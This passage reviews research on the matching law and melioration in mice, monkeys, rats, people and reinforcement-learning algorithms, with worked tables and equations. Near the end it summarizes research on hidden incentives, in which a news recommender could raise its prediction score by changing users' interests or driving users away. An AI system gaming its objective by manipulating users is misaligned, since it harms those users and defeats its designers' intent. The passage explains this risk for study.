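In *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, Ethan Trepka and colleagues looked for the source of undermatching in what an animal chooses right after each outcome. They used nearly 190,000 trials from 16 mice that licked a left or right tube for water. One side became baited on 40% of trials and the other on 10% or 5%, and the sides swapped every 40 to 80 trials. They also used more than 88,000 trials from four monkeys that chose between a circle and a square.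 In the monkeys' task, uncollected rewards did not carry over to the next trial, so a monkey earned the most by always choosing the better shape.

In both species, the best single predictor of undermatching was how inconsistently an animal behaved after choosing the worse option and getting nothing. Trepka and colleagues measured this as entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. An animal that always switches or always stays after such a loss has an entropy of 0. An animal that switches 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one that switches half the time has 1 bit. They then weighted the entropy by how often such losses happened.

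This measure explained about 50% of the variation in undermatching between blocks for the mice and 41% for the monkeys. Standard measures, such as how often an animal repeats a rewarded choice, together explained 31% and 34%. Adding the full set of entropy measures and two measures of repetition raised these figures to 74% and 57%.

Some of this relation is probably built into the measure. An animal that chooses the worse option more often undermatches more and also loses there more often, which raises its score even if its response to each loss stays the same. If it switches after half of these losses, its score is 0.1 bits when they make up 10% of its trials and 0.3 bits when they make up 30%. The measure is therefore better at showing where undermatching occurs than what causes it.

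Trepka and colleagues also tested models of the process. A standard learning model that tracks income predicted the wrong distribution of undermatching. For the monkeys, adding a memory of recent choices reduced the largest gap between the predicted and observed distributions by more than 30%. For the mice, they also had to add a memory of the last loss, which had a greater effect when rewards were harder to predict. With both additions, the gap shrank by more than 20%.

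These results are hard to reconcile with the argument that undermatching earns animals more reward. Trepka and colleagues tried a model with several timescales, and it fitted both species less well than the simpler income model. Their animals also earned more reward in blocks where they undermatched less, the opposite of what Iigaya and colleagues reported. The difference may come from the tasks. The monkeys' rewards did not stay available until collected, so each choice of the worse shape earned them less on average. The mice had much shorter blocks than Sugrue's monkeys, which may leave less time for an accurate estimate to be useful. Animals may undermatch both in environments where it increases their reward and in environments where it reduces it.

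### Damaging and silencing parts of the brain

Researchers have to interfere with the brain to find out what it needs for matching, because recordings only show which signals accompany a choice. Rudolf Cardinal and Timothy Cheung destroyed the nucleus accumbens core in 20 rats and compared them with 24 that had a sham operation (*Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*). This region, deep in the front of the brain, receives signals from dopamine neurons that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Rats with this damage tend to choose one food pellet now over four later, and Cardinal and Cheung wanted to know whether the rats had stopped noticing the difference in size.

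The rats pressed two levers on identical VI 60 s schedules with a two-second changeover delay. One lever gave four pellets at a time and the other gave one, and the levers later swapped amounts. Rats with and without the damage both preferred the larger reward and undermatched substantially. The rats with damage undermatched less, so they were at least as sensitive to reward size as the others. This suggests that their impulsive choices in earlier experiments probably came from trouble with delays.

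The experiment doesn't establish that the accumbens core causes undermatching. It varied the size of the rewards and kept their rate equal, so the effect might not extend to Herrnstein's law. When both levers gave the same reward, the rats with accumbens damage also switched levers less often, on 41% of presses compared with 49% for undamaged rats. Frequent switching evens out an animal's responses, so less switching could account for some of the improvement in matching.

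A more interesting possibility is that healthy rats credit a reward to several of the presses before it, including some on the other lever. Damaged rats may credit it mainly to the last press, and so make fewer mistakes about which lever produced it. That would fit the same study's finding that damaged rats were worse at learning to press a lever when the food came 10 or 20 seconds later. Cardinal and Cheung didn't test this explanation.

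Stoilova and colleagues temporarily silenced the medial prefrontal cortex in six rats by infusing the drug muscimol. Both ports gave equal rewards for 20 to 30 minutes, and then pokes into one of them began to bring occasional mild foot shocks. The rats shifted toward the safe port after an infusion of salt water but not after muscimol. The drug had no clear effect on how quickly another six rats reacted to a hot surface, so it probably didn't work by dulling pain, but the group was too small to rule that out. The result shows that rats need this region to shift their choices away from punishment, but not that they need it to follow changes in reward.

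The same researchers gave ten rats quinpirole, a drug that activates one type of dopamine receptor, in sessions where a 4:1 reward ratio reversed after half an hour. The rats poked the side ports less, earned fewer rewards, left some of those uncollected, and were worse at adjusting to the reversal. Dopamine may help update an animal's estimate of each option. But a rat that earns fewer rewards also has less evidence that the ratio has changed, so even an ideal detector would have taken longer to detect the change.

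## Do people match or maximize?

In 1976 C. M. Bradshaw, E. Szabadi and P. Bevan reported that people who pressed buttons for money on pairs of VI schedules came close to the matching law. But in six experiments that Pauline Horne and Fergus Lowe published in 1993, each with five adults, many people departed widely from matching. Some pressed both keys about equally whatever the schedules paid, and others pressed almost nothing but the richer key. Those who stayed on the richer key weren't maximizing either, because they missed rewards that became available on the other key.

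In *Matching since Baum (1979)*, Wearden and Burgess named people as a possible exception to the usual undermatching. Human results vary so much between individuals that the average sensitivity is a poor guide to any one person's.

### The rules people tell themselves

Adults in these experiments usually try to work out what determines when rewards arrive. Psychologists call behavior rule-governed when it follows a description of the situation, whether from the experimenter's instructions or the person's own guess. *Human choice and the matching law*, a doctoral thesis at Bangor University, cites considerable evidence that such rules help explain why people and animals behave differently on basic schedules. It also notes that, despite this difference, human choices fit the generalized matching law well in several studies.

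Some of the evidence comes from fixed-interval schedules, on which animals typically respond more as the time of the reward approaches. Adults tend either to press fast and steadily, as if they had decided that speed matters, or to press only once or twice per reward, as if they had decided that only elapsed time matters. Children too young to talk respond like the animals, and older children respond like the adults. Older children differ from infants in more than language, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of rules.

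Rewards guide choice even in people who have language. In *The performance of children on concurrent variable-interval variable-time schedules* (1976), six five-year-olds worked for candy that they could eat or trade. One of the two schedules delivered candy after irregular intervals whether or not they pressed. The share of time the children spent on a schedule rose in a straight line with its share of the rewards, though they undermatched.

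How people divide their presses probably depends on the content of the rule they follow. Someone who decides that the left button is better will stay on it, while someone who decides that a reward becomes more likely on each button the longer it is left alone will visit both. People who can accurately describe how their responses affect their rewards sometimes respond more like animals. Horne and Lowe also found that people's descriptions of the schedules corresponded to how they had pressed. But people may base their descriptions on their own pressing, so this doesn't show that the rule came first.

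*Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (Taylor, Tevis and Morris, 2026) reports that people follow the reward ratio more closely when experimenters deliver rewards more often, or use signals that rank the schedules from richest to leanest. But a ranked signal is a kind of instruction, so people who match only when they have one may be following the signal as much as the rewards.

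### A game where the quicker key loses money

Two VI schedules can't separate matching from maximizing in people or pigeons, so in 1986 Herrnstein, Drazen Prelec and William Vaughan gave 17 people a different task. Whenever a light was on, pressing either of two keys earned two cents, and then the light went off for a while. After 100 practice choices, each person had ten minutes to earn as much as they could. The experimenters advised them to complete as many choices as possible but didn't explain what controlled how long the light stayed off.

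*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) describes a game in which the delay after one key was always two seconds shorter than the delay after the other. But both delays grew with r, the share of the last ten choices that had gone to the quicker key. In a later version, the delay was 4r + 2 seconds after the quicker key and 4r + 4 seconds after the slower one.

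| Quicker key's share of choices | Delay, quicker key | Delay, slower key | Average delay | Choices in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 s | 4 s | 4 s | 150 |
| 50% | 4 s | 6 s | 5 s | 120 |
| 90% | 5.6 s | 7.6 s | 5.8 s | 103 |
| 100% | 6 s | 8 s | 6 s | 100 |

Choosing the quicker key saves two seconds immediately but adds 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten delays, or four seconds altogether. Each such choice therefore loses two seconds overall, and a person who always makes it earns 67% of the maximum possible.

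None of the 17 people maximized. All but one chose the quicker key more often than the slower one, and more than 40% chose it at least 90% of the time. In *Experiments on Stable Suboptimality in Individual Behavior*, Herrnstein considered whether people in such games gained something else that made up for the money they missed, and found no plausible candidate.

The game tests melioration, the shift toward whichever option currently gives the higher return, but it provides little evidence about the matching law. Because the two returns are never equal, only exclusive preference for one key satisfies the law, whichever key that is, as on two unequal VR schedules. Some later papers blur the distinction between melioration and matching. *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours*, for instance, calls the locally better choice "the matching option".

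### Internalities

Economists call a cost that one person's choice imposes on someone else an externality. Herrnstein and colleagues coined "internality" for cases where people ignore, or give too little weight to, an effect of their behavior on themselves later on. Their example outside the laboratory is a person who works too much. Each extra evening at the office makes life at home a little less pleasant, which makes the office look better by comparison and strengthens the habit.

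They measured the weight that a person gives to such effects with a number, μ (mu), which is 0 for a pure meliorator and 1 for a maximizer. In the game above, a choice of the quicker key saves two seconds now and costs four later, so a person should prefer the slower key when

4μ > 2

A person who counted just over half of the later cost would make the best choice every time. The 17 people in the 1986 game mostly behaved as though they counted less than that.

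When choices have no later effects, the value of μ makes no difference, and melioration and maximizing lead to the same behavior. Herrnstein and colleagues suggested that this is why standard economic analysis has worked well in many choice experiments. Herrnstein had wanted to supplement rational choice theory with the matching law, since the two predict different behavior only in some environments.

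### What moved people toward maximizing

The 1993 study examined when people take internalities into account. Volunteers at Harvard and the University of Chicago operated a "money machine" on a computer screen that dropped coins from a left or a right hopper. They earned about $10 in a session of up to an hour. Consistent maximizers typically earned about 50% more than consistent meliorators. The machine had six versions. The last column of the table gives an index that is 0 for the division of choices that melioration predicts and 1 for the division that earns the most.

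| What the person's recent choices changed | People | Condition | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of both coins, in the same direction | 64 | Last 6 choices count | 0.81 |
| | | Last 20 choices count | 0.67 |
| The value of the two coins, in opposite directions | 16 | Last 6 choices count, first round | 0.53 |
| | | Last 20 choices count, first round | 0.27 |
| The delay of both coins, equally | 24 | Last 10 choices count | 0.22 |
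| The value of both coins, equally | 20 | Last 10 choices count | 0.69 |
| The delay of both coins, with coins gained or lost | 64 | Last 3 choices count | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| | | Last 10 choices count | 0.13 to 0.39 |
| The delay of both coins, with hints | 36 | No hint | 0.14 |
| | | Vague hint | 0.27 |
| | | Explicit hint | 0.60 |

An index near the middle is ambiguous, because a person who picked keys at random would score between 0.45 and 0.6, depending on the version. Herrnstein and colleagues thought that some people chose at random when they couldn't work out what was going on.

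People consistently meliorated more when the delays depended on more of their past choices. With the delays given earlier, each choice of the quicker key adds a total of four seconds to later delays, however many past choices count. If the last three count, it adds 1.3 seconds to each of the next three delays. If the last ten count, it adds 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten, which is harder to notice. Even when only the last three choices counted, a span of about 15 seconds, people were still far from maximizing.

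The comparison between delay and value is more informative, because both versions used the same arithmetic. In the value version, the tempting key's coin was always worth 0.3 cents more than the other key's, but choosing it lowered the value of each of the next ten coins by 0.06 cents, or 0.6 cents in total. As with the delays, the later loss was exactly twice the immediate gain, and the worst strategy earned two thirds as much as the best. People chose the tempting key almost 80% of the time when it paid sooner and about 30% of the time when it paid more.

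Herrnstein and colleagues offered two explanations. The screen showed a coin's value as a number, but people had to judge the length of a delay for themselves, so an internality in delay was harder to detect. Another possibility is that people dislike a wait as it happens but can't enjoy the money until after the session.

To test whether impatience caused melioration, they ran a version in which each falling coin took away a cent. The best strategy was then to slow the coins by repeatedly choosing the quicker key, so impatience would lead people toward the best strategy instead of away from it. If impatience had been the main cause of melioration, people should have done far better in this version. They did only slightly better, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

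### Telling people the answer

In the last version, three groups of 12 people received different instructions. One group received no hint. Another read that choosing one dispenser repeatedly might speed up or slow down the payoffs from both. The third read which dispenser would speed up both payoffs and which would slow them down, so it had nearly the whole solution.

In the final third of the session, the three groups chose the losing key 86%, 73% and 40% of the time. Zero, one and three people, respectively, came close to maximizing. Two of the people with the explicit hint still meliorated. When the experimenters asked people why they hadn't followed the instructions, some had no clear answer, and others said they hadn't believed them or had changed their minds because of what they saw on the screen.

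The delays show how that could happen. Suppose a person has been choosing only the quicker key, at 6 seconds a coin, and decides to try the other one. The first choice takes 8 seconds, and the next four take 7.6, 7.2, 6.8 and 6.4. The sixth takes 6 seconds, the same as before, and only the seventh is faster. Throughout, the quicker key would still pay two seconds sooner than the other on any given choice. Someone who tested the hint for five choices could reasonably think it false.

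Knowing the answer didn't always help either. After the session, several people who had chosen badly on more than a quarter of the late trials could state a sensible rule for earning more. In the group with the vague hint, the losing key's share of choices rose from 58% in the first two thirds of the session to 73% in the last third.

According to *Effects of feedback and educational training on maximization in choice tasks* (2002), Herrnstein's experiments show that feedback and experience lead people away from maximizing under very general conditions. The 1993 results are more mixed, because people got steadily closer to maximizing over the session when both coins' values moved in the same direction.

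### More feedback and more practice

Later researchers looked for ways to make people better at the game. In *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice*, Tunney and Shanks (2002) reported four experiments in which one option always paid more on the current trial and the other paid more over all trials. They found that people mostly chose well when the payoffs differed in size and meliorated when they differed in probability. Practice without rewards overcame the melioration in the probability version.

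The result fits the difference between coin values and coin delays. A payoff's size is visible on every trial, but a single win or loss gives very little information about its probability. In a hypothetical case where one option pays off 60% of the time and another 50%, a person would need to try each about 200 times to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. If the probabilities also change with the person's recent choices, it is very hard to see how a choice reduces later rewards.

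Hansjörg Neth and his colleagues expected feedback to help people maximize. In *Melioration Dominates Maximization* (Neth, Sims and Gray, 2006), people played a version of Tunney and Shanks's game and were frequently told how much they could expect to earn and how much the best strategy would earn, but they kept meliorating. In a related experiment by the same researchers, 19 of 22 people showed a clear bias toward melioration, whichever kind of feedback they received.

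This makes it unlikely that people meliorate out of a belief that they are already doing well. But feedback like that given by Neth and colleagues shows people that they could earn more, not which choices would achieve it. The explicit hint in the 1993 study gave almost exactly that missing information, and it had a much larger effect.

### Is melioration a reasonable guess?

Psychologists now often call this kind of task the Harvard game, and many have read the results as evidence that people are irrational or impulsive. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) disagreed in *Melioration as rational choice*. They asked what an ideal learner would do without knowing how the game works, and concluded that an unbiased learner would meliorate as the best way to maximize long-term gain. On this view, people who meliorate are trying to maximize while uncertain about what their choices affect.

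A simplified version of the 1986 game shows the logic. A new player doesn't know whether past choices affect the delays. If they don't, the quicker key saves two seconds per choice. If they do, it loses two seconds per choice overall. A player who thinks that the chance of a lasting effect is P should choose the slower key only if

4P > 2

This is the same condition as before, with P in place of μ. A person who is 30% sure that the later cost exists will make the same choices as one who knows it exists but cares about it only 30% as much as they should. We can't tell these two people apart from their overall division of choices, so the finding that people meliorate doesn't by itself show that they are impulsive.

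The explanation is weaker for people who could have tested the possibility at little loss. With the delays above, a player in a 15-minute session who tries the slower key ten times in a row at the start and then chooses correctly will earn about 70 more coins than one who always takes the quicker key. If past choices don't affect the delays, the ten trials waste about 20 seconds, or three coins. The test is therefore worth making even if the player sees only a 5% chance that a run of choices changes the delays.

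A supporter of Sims's argument could reply that the player doesn't know which test to make. The delays might depend on the last choice, on alternating, on the pace of pressing or on many other things, and trying each would use up the session. If so, how reasonable melioration is depends on what people expect before they start. In daily life, people often expect their choices to have later effects. Herrnstein and colleagues pointed out that people fast during the day to enjoy dinner more, and that many customs, such as fixed working hours and three meals a day, limit choices that might otherwise go wrong.

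If uncertainty is the whole explanation, people who know and believe the rules should maximize. The explicit hint moved people much closer to maximizing, but only 3 of 12 did so. Some of the others said they doubted the hint, so the experiment didn't cleanly test people who believed the rules. A better test would let people see the delay formula, or watch the delays change as an imaginary player makes different choices, before they play for money.

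### Basketball shots

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter sets the reward schedules, and it matters whether the measured rewards could have differed from the choices. In 2000 Timothy Vollmer and Jason Bourret compared college basketball players' two-point and three-point shots with the baskets those shots produced. They counted a successful three-point shot as 1.5 times as rewarding as a successful two-point shot, and the players' division of shots came close to what the matching law predicts.

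But players can only score from shots they take. Suppose a player takes 300 shots in a season and makes 34% of the three-pointers and 48% of the two-pointers.

| Three-pointers' share of shots | Points from three-pointers | Points from two-pointers | Three-pointers' share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 77 | 216 | 26% |
| 50% | 153 | 144 | 52% |
| 75% | 230 | 72 | 76% |

The player appears to match however they divide their shots, because the two kinds of shot are worth nearly the same on average, 1.02 points and 0.96. The same problem arises with pigeons on ratio schedules, where the data fall on a line whatever the bird does. It also arises with chess openings, to which researchers have applied the equation too, because a player's wins with an opening grow with the number of games in which they use it.

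The two shots may have nearly equal returns because players shift toward whichever has the higher average return and defenders respond by guarding it more closely, as happens with Herrnstein's imaginary tennis player. But a player who maximized would compare the value of one more shot of each kind, not the averages. To tell matching from maximizing, researchers would need to know how much a player's success rate falls as they take more of a given shot, and season totals don't show this.

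A rule change is more informative because it alters the payoff for reasons unrelated to any one player's choices. For example, the National Basketball Association moved its three-point line closer to the basket for three seasons in the mid-1990s, which made the shot easier. Comparing the seasons before and after such a change can show whether players respond to the payoff, but not whether they match or maximize.

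### Conversation

Conversation has a similar problem. If two listeners each nod at one sentence in ten, a speaker who ignores the nods will still seem to match, because however they divide their talk, each listener's share of the nods will be about the same as their share of the sentences.

Researchers can avoid this by controlling the approval themselves. In 1974 Randall Conger and Peter Killeen had people talk with others who secretly worked for the experimenters and expressed approval at different rates. The speakers divided their talking time roughly in proportion to the approval each gave, and the result became a standard example of matching in everyday life.

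Carsta Simon and William Baum tried to repeat it in 2017 with nine German speakers. Each speaker had two 90-minute conversations with two research assistants, who gave approval on independent VI schedules. In one conversation, an assistant gave approval only when the speaker was making eye contact. Simon and Baum did not replicate the earlier result.

Their failure is stronger evidence than a close fit from an uncontrolled conversation would be, because timers controlled when approval was available and the speaker's choices couldn't produce the proportions automatically. Rewards may still influence talk, since a listener also rewards a speaker by answering, asking questions or looking interested, and the experimenters could schedule only the approving remarks.

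### Where children spend their time

Taylor, Tevis and Morris studied seven children aged three to seven. Six had autism and one had a developmental delay. A line of tape divided a playroom in half, with toys on both sides. A therapist sat on one side, made friendly remarks when the child was on that side, and switched sides every two minutes. At first, the children showed little interest in where the therapist was. The researchers then had the therapist offer each child's favorite forms of play, such as tickling or tossing a ball.

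Taylor and colleagues fitted the generalized matching law to the last session before the change and the first after it, using the time the therapist spent on each side in place of the reward ratio. The children's average sensitivity rose from 0.01 to 0.37. Four of the seven children were new to the study. Three of them spent more time near the therapist at first, but that time soon fell again, and the fourth hardly changed.

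Reward depends much less on choice here than in basketball, because the therapist moved by the clock except when a child asked them to come over. But the matching law concerns the reward obtained, and the therapist's position measures only the reward on offer. A child who stays away from the therapist gets no play. The arrangement also can't separate matching from maximizing, because a child who wanted as much play as possible would follow the therapist everywhere and have a sensitivity of about 1.

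The estimates come from five 90-second stretches of a single eight-minute session. In two of these, the therapist stayed on one side throughout, and the researchers had to add one second to the empty side's time to get a ratio. Those two points account for about 95% of the spread in the therapist's ratios, so they largely determine the slope. Arthur, a five-year-old in the study, crossed the room once, when the therapist first moved, and stayed on that side for the rest of the session. His sensitivity of 0.75 was the highest of the seven.

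Taylor and colleagues also describe an earlier study that changed the rewards by training parents. Before the training, the parents responded more to their children's difficult behavior than to their good behavior, and the children behaved accordingly. Afterward, the parents responded more to good behavior, and the children's behavior improved in proportion to the change in their parents' responses. Because the training came from outside the family, the study is better evidence than a correlation from one set of observations that the rewards affected the children. But the researchers could fit the equation only to the families as a group, so they could not estimate any one child's sensitivity.

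## Do reward-trained algorithms match or maximize?

Researchers have to infer the rule behind a pigeon's or a person's choices, but they know a computer program's rule because somebody wrote it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from rewards. Most of its algorithms are designed to earn as much reward as possible, but Sakai and Fukai proved in 2008 that many of them match instead, because they leave out one part of the problem.

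### Two effects of choosing an option more often

Suppose a learner picks option 1 with probability p on every trial, whatever it did before, and otherwise picks option 2. If r1 and r2 are the returns, or average rewards per choice of each option, its average reward is

r = p × r1 + (1 − p) × r2

Raising p slightly changes r in two ways. It moves some choices from option 2 to option 1, which helps if option 1 has the higher return. It can also change the returns themselves, just as pecking a VI key more often lowers the reward per peck. Together, these give the slope of the average reward:

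dr/dp = (r1 − r2) + [p × dr1/dp + (1 − p) × dr2/dp]

The part before the brackets can be called the choice effect, and the part inside them the payoff effect. When a mixture of both options earns the most, the two effects add up to zero at that mixture.

A learner can estimate the choice effect by comparing past rewards from the two options. The payoff effect is harder to estimate, because the learner has to know how its earlier choices changed its later rewards. Sakai and Fukai suggested that a brain with little knowledge of its environment may ignore the payoff effect. It would then stop adjusting its choices when r1 − r2 is zero, which is when the matching law holds.

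The same argument covers any number of options. If two options in use had different returns, moving choices from the worse to the better would still seem to help, so the learner could not have settled. The proof doesn't depend on a particular algorithm or reward schedule, but it assumes that the learner can adjust its choice probabilities smoothly in any direction. It also doesn't show that a learner will settle, only where it would if it did.

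This also explains why a bird that matches loses no reward on two VI schedules but loses a lot on a VI-VR pair. On two VI keys, moving a peck from one key to the other raises the return on the first and lowers it on the second, and at the matching point these changes cancel. On a VI-VR pair, the VR key's return never changes, so nothing offsets the drop in the VI key's return.

### An example in which matching earns less

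In Sakai and Fukai's example, a learner chooses between two options, and its chance of reward depends on its current choice and the one before it. Option 1 is never rewarded right after option 1 and always rewarded right after option 2. Option 2 is rewarded 20% of the time after option 1 and 40% of the time after option 2. A learner that ignores its last choice and picks option 1 with probability p gets an average return of 1 − p when it chooses option 1 and 0.4 − 0.2p when it chooses option 2.

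| Share of choices to option 1 | Return, option 1 | Return, option 2 | Average reward | Choice effect | Payoff effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 25% (maximizing) | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.45 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 75% (matching) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

When option 1 makes up 25% of choices, it yields more than twice as much reward per choice as option 2. A learner that accounts for only the choice effect will therefore choose option 1 more often, and each increase lowers the reward from both options. The increase stops at 75%, where the learner receives 0.25 per choice. It would have received 0.40 by never choosing option 1.

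An average reward of 0.45 is the best possible only for a learner that ignores its last choice. A learner that strictly alternates between the options earns 1 on every choice of option 1 and 0.2 on every choice of option 2, for an average of 0.6.

### Which algorithms match

Sakai and Fukai simulated several standard algorithms on this task. One was the actor-critic. Its critic keeps a running average of the reward, and its actor keeps a score for each option and chooses options with higher scores more often. An option's score rises when choosing it yields more than the average and falls when it yields less. With an even split in the example, the average is 0.4 and option 1 yields 0.5, so option 1's score tends to rise. The scores stop drifting only when both options yield the average, so that their returns are equal.

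The actor-critic, the closely related direct actor, melioration and local matching all matched. Local matching divides choices in proportion to recent income, like the model that Sugrue and colleagues fitted to their monkeys' choices.

Q-learning without memory of past choices did not match. This algorithm estimates each option's return and bases its choices on the difference between the estimates:

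p / (1 − p) = e^(β(r1 − r2))

β sets how sharply the learner responds to a difference in returns. If the returns are equal, the right side is 1 and the learner splits its choices evenly, so it can't stay at 75%. With β at 4, the equation holds when option 1 gets about 61% of the choices. The learner then earns about 0.35, more than the matching algorithms earn, although it doesn't account for the payoff effect.

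In Sakai and Fukai's simulation with β at 32, the Q-learner eventually chose only option 2, which earns 0.4, probably because it stopped trying option 1. If its estimate for option 1 has fallen to 0.1 and its estimate for option 2 has risen to 0.4, it tries option 1 only about once in 15,000 trials, so it almost never gets the reward that option 1 always gives after a run of option 2.

Zschache's Q-learning version of melioration, however, nearly always chooses the option with the higher average reward, rather than setting the odds of each choice by the difference between the averages. If this keeps the two averages equal, the learner matches. So whether Q-learning matches depends on how the program turns its estimates into choices.

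### When payoffs don't depend on past choices

When an option's payoff does not depend on how often the learner chooses it, the algorithms that match move toward choosing only the better option.

Suppose one option is rewarded on 65% of choices and the other on 30%, as in one task discussed below. The choice effect is always 0.35, so the better option's share keeps growing, as it does under melioration on two VR schedules. But a Q-learner with β = 4 would keep choosing the worse option about 20% of the time, which violates the matching law.

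Forgetting can also make a learner split its choices. In *Reinforcement with Fading Memories*, Xu and Yun (2019) analyzed a learner that chooses each option in proportion to the rewards it still remembers getting from that option, though every option keeps a small minimum chance of being chosen. Each option gives rewards at a fixed rate while the learner stays with it. In one example, four options give rewards at rates of 8, 6, 4 and 2.

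| Option's reward rate | Share of choices, slow forgetting | Share of choices, fast forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81% | 37% |
| 6 | 6% | 29% |
| 4 | 6% | 21% |
| 2 | 6% | 13% |

Forgetting is slow or fast relative to how often the learner makes a new choice. With slow forgetting, the learner chooses the best option nearly every time, apart from the minimum reserved for the others. With fast forgetting, the learner remembers only the rewards from its latest option by the time it chooses again. If that option is rich, the learner remembers more rewards and is more likely to stay there.

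The shares in the last column are roughly proportional to the reward rates, but they do not satisfy the matching law, because the richest option yields four times as much reward as the poorest for the same amount of time. This pattern is closer to probability matching. An algorithm that divides its effort among options with fixed reward rates is therefore not following the matching law.

### Remembering past choices

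Sakai and Fukai also showed that a learner can match and maximize at the same time if its choices depend on the right information. In reinforcement learning, the information that a choice depends on is called the state.

In the example above, the right state is the learner's last choice. After option 1, option 2 gives a reward of 0.2 and option 1 gives nothing. After option 2, option 1 gives 1 and option 2 gives 0.4. These four rewards are fixed, so the learner no longer overlooks any effect of its choices on them. A learner that keeps separate choice probabilities for each last choice can learn to alternate and average 0.6 per choice.

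An actor-critic was also tested on a harder task, in which the reward depended on the current choice and the two before it. The best sequence is to choose option 1 twice, then option 2 twice, and repeat. The next table shows the average rewards calculated from the task's payoffs.

| What the learner remembers | Best possible reward per choice | Reward per choice when matching |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.60 |
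| Its last choice | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Its last two choices | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The actor-critic also estimates how much reward tends to follow each state, so it credits a choice for leading to a good state as well as for its immediate reward. In the simulations, it earned the maximum possible reward only when it remembered both earlier choices.

The right state is often hard to find and slow to learn from. On two VI schedules, it includes how long ago the learner last visited each option. *Adaptive learning and decision-making under uncertainty by metaplastic synapses* notes that the best behavior on such schedules is a fixed repeating sequence of choices. In Herrnstein, Prelec and Vaughan's money game with human players, the delays depended on the last ten choices, which can form 1,024 sequences. A learner that treated each sequence as a separate state would need far more than ten minutes of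 practice.

Sakai and Fukai suggested that matching may be so common across species and tasks because animals seldom know which parts of their history matter. They also suggested that using the wrong information could produce undermatching and overmatching. This second idea is hard to test without separate evidence of what the animal remembers, because a theorist could explain almost any departure from matching by supposing that the animal used some kind of wrong information.

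### How a brain might learn this way

Two years earlier, Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, had reached a similar result by considering synapses, the connections between nerve cells. They proposed that a synapse changes according to the covariance between reward and neural activity, meaning how far the two rise and fall together. One such rule is

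change in synapse = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × activity

Suppose a cell's activity is 1 when the learner chooses option 1 and 0 when it chooses option 2. The covariance is then

p × (1 − p) × (r1 − r2)

The covariance between choice and reward is the difference between the two options' returns (average reward per choice) multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. It is zero when the returns are equal, so under a covariance rule the synapse stops changing, on average, when the learner matches. It is also zero when p is 0 or 1, meaning the learner always chooses the same option. Loewenstein and Seung proved that covariance rules in general lead to matching, and simulated two networks that matched.

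Subtracting the average reward is essential because otherwise every reward would strengthen the synapse and nothing would weaken it. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* interprets the average as the reward the animal expects. Each option yields as much reward as the animal expects only when the animal matches, so the synapses stay the same only then. In that study's model of the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain involved in learning about odors, matching required a covariance-based rule.

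*Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity* considers what happens when a synapse doesn't subtract the average reward completely, as real synapses probably don't. If it subtracts only 90%, an average reward counts as slightly better than expected, so in a learner that matches, the synapse still strengthens a little each time the cell is active. It keeps growing and may reach its limit, far from the strength the theory predicts.

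*Covariance-Based Synaptic Plasticity in an Attractor Network Model Accounts for Fast Adaptation* later used the covariance rule in a network model to explain how fast animals that move freely between two options adapt to new reward rates. These models show that synapses could produce matching this way, but not that they do. Loewenstein and Seung proposed testing the idea by making rewards depend directly on random fluctuations in neural activity as well as on choices.

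### Giving earlier choices credit for later rewards

*Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity* also shows that the learner maximizes if the synapse responds to the sum of the covariances of the current reward with all past activity, rather than with current activity alone.

Sakai and Fukai's two-option example shows why. When a learner without memory splits its choices evenly, the covariance between the reward and the current choice of option 1 is 0.25 × 0.2, or +0.05. The average reward is 0.1 on trials that follow option 1 and 0.7 on trials that follow option 2, so the covariance with the previous choice is 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.7), or −0.15. The two covariances sum to −0.10, which pushes the learner away from option 1. The matching rule leaves out the covariance with the previous choice, which equals the payoff effect multiplied by p(1 − p).

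A learner can also credit each choice with the reward it brings immediately plus a fraction of the next reward.

| Weight on the next reward | Share of choices to option 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 55% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.45 |

A weight of one half recovers nearly 90% of the possible gain. The weight works like Herrnstein's μ, which measures how much people take into account the later effects of their own choices. Passing credit back one trial is enough in this example because each choice affects only the next reward. On a variable-interval schedule, the effects of a choice last longer, so the learner has to pass credit further back.

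Assigning credit and remembering past choices solve different problems. A learner that assigns credit fully but doesn't remember its past choices earns 0.45 here, because it can't alternate.

### When designers want a learner to ignore its effects

In the cases so far, ignoring the payoff effect has been a defect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, considered systems whose designers may want the algorithm to ignore it. Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by getting better at predicting, or by changing users' interests or driving some users away so that the remaining clicks are easier to predict. The company probably wants only the first method.

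Krueger and colleagues called an incentive "hidden" when it is present but the learner behaves as if it were absent. They tested for this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Each defection earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. People in Herrnstein, Prelec and Vaughan's money game faced the same trade-off.

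Here, though, a learner passes the test by defecting, because this shows that only the present reward affects its choices. The standard algorithm REINFORCE passed when Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore future rewards. REINFORCE adjusts the probability of each choice according to the rewards that follow it. With future rewards excluded, it responded only to the choice effect and defected almost exclusively, because defecting always has the higher return.

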